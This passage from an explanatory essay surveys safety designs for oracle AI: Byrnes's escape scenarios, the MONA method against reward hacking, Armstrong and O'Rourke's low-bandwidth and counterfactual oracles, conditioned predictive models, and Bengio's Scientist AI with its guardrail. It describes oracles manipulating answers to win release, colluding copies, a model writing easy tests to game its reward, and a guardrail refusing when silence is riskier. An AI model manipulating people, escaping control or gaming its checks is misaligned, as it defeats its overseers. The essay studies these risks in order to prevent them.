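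In Byrnes's other accident, the AI breaks out of its computer while people think it is designing microscopic machines, before there is a plan for them to read. He argued that getting a plan that needs new insights requires building something like an agent whose goal is to come up with the plan. This agent would choose which articles to reread and which possibilities to think through, and it might set itself side projects, such as learning more about boron chemistry. But seizing more computers would also help it learn boron chemistry, and Byrnes knew of no way to make a powerful AI that would definitely confine itself to actions inside its own computer.

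Reading the plan first does not prevent this accident. The defense has to be the restriction that makes the system an oracle, which is hard to enforce on a system that does research by writing and running its own programs. How likely the accident is depends on whether planning about thinking leads to planning about the world. Byrnes gave an argument for this but no evidence.

Wentworth thought a third accident was more central than either of these. His example is a person who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works as promised, and he shares it online without ever thinking to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The AI gave a correct answer, without tricking anyone or escaping, but the question left out most of what the person cared about, just as the woman with the painful knee left out her marathons.

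Reading the plan helps with this accident only if the reader thinks of the right question, which he has already failed to do once. A second reader might do better, and so might a separate oracle asked the descriptive question "What could go wrong if everyone had one of these?" Byrnes replied that he would rank the trap and the escape at least as high as this accident, but he didn't think the ranking was worth much argument, since a safe design has to prevent all three.

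### Rewarding steps for foresight alone

Some of these problems begin in training. When developers reward a system for the final result of a long task, every step that helped produce the reward becomes more likely, including steps that weakened the check on the result. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to stop this called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each step when the system takes it, according to how well it seems to serve the goal, and later events don't change the score. The overseer can consider long-term consequences, but the system gets no reward for using one step to set up a higher score on a later one.

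In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program passes easy tests every time and thorough tests 60% of the time, and that an overseer rates the easy tests 3 out of 10 and the thorough ones 9. If only passing counts, training teaches the model to write easy tests. Under MONA, the model is rewarded for its tests according to the overseer's rating, before the program exists, so training favors thorough tests. In the actual experiment, ordinary training produced a model that made its tests easy, and MONA didn't.

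This is close to what people who ask for advice would want. A system trained this way has no incentive to recommend a step today just to make the patient easier to persuade next month. But as with every approval score, a single step that immediately fools the overseer still earns a high score, so MONA removes only the tricks that take several steps.

The method also limits the system to what the overseer can foresee. If Deep Blue had learned under an overseer who couldn't see why its pawn move was good, she would have scored the move low, and training would have made Deep Blue less likely to play it. Developers could raise the limit by giving her a stronger AI to help with the scoring, but she would then have to decide how far to trust its advice.

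## Oracles limited to safer kinds of question

Operators who doubt they can check an oracle's plans could try not to ask for any. Researchers have proposed oracles that only pick from a short list, only make forecasts, or only judge plans that come from elsewhere. Users of these oracles still want help deciding what to do, so someone or something still has to plan.

### Picking from a short list

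In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which an oracle is far more intelligent than its users and chooses answers to maximize a reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, after which it would collect the largest possible reward. Such an oracle would give such an answer to every question.

Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can't give it, because the operators write a list of harmless answers and the oracle must pick one. People act on the answer, and the operators pay the reward once they see the results. For the question "Which of these stocks will do best this week?", the reward is

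(number of stocks − rank of the chosen stock) / (number of stocks − 1).

With five stocks, naming the one that turns out best earns 1, naming the third best earns 0.5, and naming the worst earns 0.

This rule does nothing to discourage planning. Suppose the five stocks would gain 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% if the oracle said nothing. If naming a stock makes people buy it, adding half a point to its gain, the oracle earns the full reward only by naming the 5% stock. But if naming a stock adds two and a half points, the oracle can earn the full reward by naming the 3%, 4% or 5% stock, since any of them would finish on top once named, and its answer decides which one does. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

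The design can also take prescriptive questions, such as "Which of these research projects should we fund?" Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick does. The judges' assessment can be entirely subjective. People do part of the planning by drawing up the list of projects, and the oracle does another part by comparing their consequences. The design's safety comes from limiting the oracle to that list.

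The list has to be short, which limits how much the oracle can say. Suppose operators trust a single digit as an answer and want the code for the ten-wheel lock. If the lock is badly made, so that each wheel loosens at the right digit, they can check one digit, give the reward, shut the oracle down and ask a new one for the next digit. If the lock is well made, they can't check anything until they have all ten digits. Ten oracles would then be waiting for their rewards, and their digits could together form a message that gets them all released.

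### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, can give answers of any length. It works like this:

1. A user asks for a number F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, say 1%.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward, and only then read what it wrote.
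4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the real profit and pays the reward.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the draw erased the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a "proper scoring rule", a score whose average is highest when o equals the average value of F. A common one is −(F − o)², whose average is

−(variance of F) − (average of F − o)².

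The oracle can affect only the last term, which is best when its answer equals the average. Because it earns a reward only after an erasure, the relevant average covers only cases where nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer earns nothing, provided it cannot manipulate the automatic system.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies. Suppose one company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read a forecast. If investors and customers do read one, the company makes 70% of that 6 plus 60% of the predicted profit. The counterfactual oracle answers 6, and if people read it, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would answer 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate partly because it raised the profit. In the experiment, a small network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but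 not on published ones.

The counterfactual oracle is a predictor, so it suits descriptive questions. But "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure, since otherwise there is no outcome to score the answer against. A drug company with 1,000 candidate compounds could ask about each one. With a 1% chance of erasure, it would run about ten trials to give the oracle an incentive to predict accurately, and it would get forecasts for the other 990 compounds, from which it could pick the best. The company would then be planning by Karnofsky's method, using the oracle only for predictions.

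A cleverer user could ask, "What treatment plan will our research team have written by the end of next year?" If the draw erases the answer, the team works for a year without help, and the automatic system compares the team's plan with the oracle's. Otherwise the team gets its own plan a year early. The question is descriptive, but the answer is a plan, and the oracle has to work out in advance what the team would have found. The design has moved the planning from the people to the oracle, though it limits the result to something the team could have produced. The team must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle might then predict what people do after reading the second one's answer, which brings back the influence the design was meant to remove.

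### Text from a world where somebody succeeded

Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2023) explored a related use of language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat the model as a predictor of text and look for observations they can give it to make a useful continuation likely. For example, a user might supply the title, date and opening lines of a paper reporting a cure for a disease and have the model predict the rest, without ever asking it to choose anything.

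The predictor does the planning when it predicts the imagined author's work. As with the question about a doctor who never makes a mistake, it can accurately describe an undiscovered cure only by finding it.

A predictor can avoid this work if some other text fits the opening just as well. Many real pages announce cures that don't exist, so an accurate continuation might be quackery or fiction. The user has to supply enough evidence to make a real cure the most likely explanation for the opening.

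But evidence of success also changes who the author is likely to be. Suppose that people write 90% of the medical papers dated 2040 and AI systems write the other 10%, and that one human paper in 10,000 contains a real cure, compared with one AI paper in 100. Learning that a paper contains a real cure then raises the chance that an AI wrote it from 10% to about 92%. If that AI had aims of its own, an accurate prediction of its paper would include any trap it had planted.

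This was a central worry for Hubinger and colleagues. They suggest asking for help that is only somewhat beyond what people can already do, and describing to the predictor a world in which very advanced AI is unlikely to exist. These precautions work by changing whose planning the predictor imitates.

### A predictor of facts

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 estimates whether statements are true instead of imitating the people who wrote them. Its world model writes out theories of what causes what and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they explain the data. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The system treats "somebody wrote that this drug works" as an observed fact and "this drug works" as one of several possible explanations, such as that the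 writer wanted to sell the drug.

A patient could ask the Scientist AI how likely he is to recover if he takes the drug. Another AI's operators could use it as a guardrail by asking how likely a proposed action is to break a safety rule under any plausible reading of that rule. They would block the action if the probability was too high. The other AI would do the planning, and the Scientist AI would only judge the other AI's proposed actions.

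The proposal also includes a planner. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to help with research, so they add a program that suggests experiments, favoring those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally plausible. One experiment has a 90% chance of success under one theory and 10% under the other, while a second experiment has chances of 55% and 45%. The first experiment would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average and the second about 0.007, so the program would nearly always suggest the first. The program chooses actions by their predicted results, but it is designed to gain knowledge, people carry out the experiments, and a guardrail screens them.

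Bengio and colleagues concede that prescriptive questions could undo the design. Someone could ask what to do and feed back the results, as with the blood pressure pills, but they write that merely asking for action plans could also bring back some of the risks of an agent. A system that returns the most likely plans, given that the goal was reached, will favor plans that succeed often, much as a system trained on rewards would. If the goal is hard to reach safely, those plans may exploit loopholes in the safety rules. They mainly propose asking about imaginary worlds in which the AI's output has no effect, and having a second copy of the Scientist AI check whether releasing an answer would do harm.

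Commenters on Bengio and colleagues' summary thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. One pointed out that even a language model merely predicts the next token, so being able to describe a system as a non-agent proves little. He also expected a powerful generator of theories about the world to form theories about itself, and thought questions about imaginary worlds would fail if copies of the system colluded. A defender agreed that people can make an oracle more agentic by asking it for plans, but thought this much less worrying than wiring it into a feedback loop. The reply was that this was plausible but not certain.

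Another commenter asked what happens if people use an oracle's answers in an obvious way, such as loading a control program it gives them straight into a robot. Suppose they ask which program would make a cleaning robot finish soonest. The true answer is the fastest program, even if that program makes the robot knock over a vase the question didn't mention.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio is now pursuing the idea through a nonprofit called LawZero. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. By September 2026 it had also received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

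Its main technical result so far is a safety argument that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It concerns only the part that predicts. Developers train this predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor anyway, meaning one that would raise the risk of some serious harm above a set limit even with a guardrail in place. They prove that

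chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Among possible predictors that score equally well on the training objective, some share is dangerous before training begins. R is the largest such share at any score, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The proof does not supply these numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern an idealized system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but gives no finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments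 to test the assumptions. In July 2026 LawZero received computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

The 2026 design openly moves the planning into separate code around the predictor, where people can inspect it. This code decides what to ask the predictor, what to do with the answers and what to withhold. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail this week. If the forecast is "yes", depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails, and if it is "no", the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so the code chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. The choice still depends on consequences, but auditors can read the rule.

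The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. LawZero says its current research is on agentic extensions, which suggests even its supporters expect users to want more than predictions.

### Who plans instead

Some users lose very little when an oracle refuses prescriptive questions. The woman with the painful knee already has three treatments in mind, so she can ask what would happen with each. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses can lose much more, because he may need the oracle to tell him which treatments to consider.

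A refusal can also do harm directly. The guardrail in the 2026 design withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. Bengio and colleagues note that this assumes silence is safe, and that situations where silence carries risks need a separate analysis. For a patient who is getting worse, silence may well be riskier than answering.

If the oracle won't plan, the user may turn to a doctor, write a program that puts every option to the oracle, or use a different AI that gives advice freely. In the last case, the oracle can end up as the only check on the other AI's plans, and it protects the user less than its error rate suggests. Suppose the oracle wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans. A planner that submits one harmful plan will probably fail, but one that submits 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved,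 if the oracle's mistakes are independent.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016) argues that people will choose the unrestricted system anyway. People who ask Google Maps for a route mostly want to be at their destination and would rather not drive. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the firm more than twice as fast. Gwern also cites chess contests between teams of people and computers. People at first chose most of the moves, then chose among the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

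Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent could imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This part of the argument proves less than it appears to, because most of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, such as which part of an input to concentrate on or which examples to train on, and an oracle can make those too. An oracle does lose the ability to run its own experiments and to act quickly. The economic argument has held up better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which acts as well as advises, is the kind of product Gwern predicted people would want.

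Byrnes replied to Gwern in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. He later described the accidents that could follow from asking an AI for a plan, and has since added a note that the post contains errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking, but its arguments are still useful. He assumed that researchers had worked out how to build a safe oracle, and asked only whether competition made this pointless. He argued that every safe design will face a more powerful and less safe rival, so people will eventually have to agree not to build the rival. They might as well stop at oracles, because "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a simple rule that outsiders might be able to check. Commenters doubted that the rule would hold. One noted that people can remain part of a process without making much difference to it, and that a company would insist its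 latest upgrade was still not general enough to count as AGI.

Byrnes's arguments give reasons both for and against restricting the questions too. His simple rule limits the machine's output, and a ban on asking what to do would be much harder to check, since askers can get a plan out of yes/no questions. But he also wanted a technical barrier to keep a rogue employee from easily converting a permitted system into a dangerous one. If the oracle already plans, a short program is enough to convert it, while someone who steals a pure predictor still has to supply the search.

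He also hoped that people could use an oracle to design better oracles, and eventually a safe agent. "How should we build a safe agent?" is about as hard as prescriptive questions get. An operator who disallowed that question could still have the oracle judge people's designs, but people would have to think of a good one themselves.
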